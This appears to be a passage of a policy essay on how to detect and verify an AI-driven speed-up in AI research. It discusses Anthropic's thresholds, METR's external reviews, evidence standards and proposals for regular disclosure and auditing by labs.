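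Capability scores take about eight months to show a doubling, so waiting to observe one means acting late. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time these indicators show an acceleration, the research behind it is finished, and better models may already be working on their successors.

Acting on forecasts avoids this delay, but even well-informed forecasts can be wrong. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Outsiders also can't check Anthropic's forecasts, because the company had METR withhold them.

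A company could publish a forecast without revealing the methods behind it. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 on Anthropic's index in November 2026. If scores rose at twice the old rate, the best score would reach about 210 a year later, compared with 195 at the old rate. Outsiders could test forecasts like this, and after checking a few, they would know how far to trust the company's next one.

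A single cut-off is also too precise for evidence as uncertain as METR's. A company that had to be 95% sure of a doubling might wait years to act, while one that acted on its best estimate could move back and forth across the threshold with each new model. Anthropic's policy mentions the possible remedy of adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds that trigger milder precautions. For example, reaching 1.5 times the earlier pace could trigger outside review before anyone had to decide whether the pace had doubled.

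### How much proof of the cause

Anthropic requires only that AI be a plausible explanation for a substantial part of the doubling. METR's estimate of 80% easily meets that low standard, and Tadepalli's 44% probably does too, so their disagreement about research compute hardly matters here.

A stricter rule could reverse the result. If AI alone had to double the pace, METR's figures would fall short, because AI accounts for an increase from 1 to only about 1.7. If the rule required 90% confidence that algorithms were the cause, the odds would have to be at least 9 to 1. In the illustrative example, the observer who counted the lab's disclosure once had odds of 6 to 1 and would wait. Counting it twice gave the other observer odds of 12 to 1, which would be enough to act.

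The right standard of evidence depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Anthropic's planned precautions are mostly security, monitoring and testing, which would be useful even after a false alarm, so a low standard is reasonable. A rule that stopped a company from training new models would justify requiring more evidence. A regulator could still presume that AI caused a doubling unless the company showed otherwise. The company has the compute records, and this presumption would give it a reason to disclose them.

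### Who checks

Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met its threshold, and its outside reviewers have worked under changing terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, their October review for METR, that Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it did neither. They worked only from the company's internal report and expected later reviews to have different terms. By November METR had far more access, but Anthropic still controlled the evidence. Brinsa quotes METR as admitting that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

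Likelihood ratios can also measure how much an independent check strengthens a piece of evidence. Suppose a lab states that its training compute stayed on trend. If the lab's reporting is reliable, the probability that it would say this is 80% under an algorithm-driven acceleration and 4% under a compute-driven one, a ratio of 20. If its reporting is unreliable, the probability is 50% in both cases. With a 30% chance that the reporting is unreliable, the ratio falls to about 4. An audit that reduces this chance to 5% raises the ratio to about 12, which makes the statement about three times as strong as it was without the audit.

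### Proposals for regular reporting

In a 2025 submission on the US government's AI plans, METR recommended measuring how far leading American developers had automated their research. It also suggested preparing for rules that would require companies to report training runs above a certain size. The EU already requires developers to record training compute, but not to publish it. The metrics proposed by Chan and colleagues would provide much of the missing information about automation.

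METR has since proposed that developers share more about their training and about the capabilities of models they use only internally. It suggests giving sensitive details to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries instead of the public, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. METR recognises that disclosure could leak valuable information to competitors and that companies might avoid looking for problems they would have to report.

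Protecting trade secrets is a serious objection to publishing details of training methods, because helping other labs go faster would be a safety problem as well as a commercial one. The objection is much weaker for growth rates. If a lab reports that its research compute has tripled in two years, competitors learn little about its methods. A month after METR's assessment, Anthropic published pretraining losses for three unreleased models, so a lab can disclose some internal figures when it wants to.

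A fixed list of measures and dates would prevent companies from skipping a measurement or publishing only the most favourable of five. They could still define the measures to suit themselves, so an auditor would need to check a sample of the underlying records.

Outside assessments can already cover several companies at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. The study did not measure acceleration, and the most useful evidence for that is probably more commercially sensitive. But a similar study of acceleration could show whether labs sped up when their agents improved or when they bought more chips, which a review of one company cannot.

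Anthropic's commitments so far are narrower. Mowshowitz reads its October filing as accepting outside evaluators inside the company regardless of what competitors do, but adopting its other proposals for controlling the pace of AI development only if the whole industry takes part. He has also backed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let legislators see METR's full evidence without making it public. But a subpoena would provide the evidence only once, and detecting a change of pace requires the same measurements every quarter.
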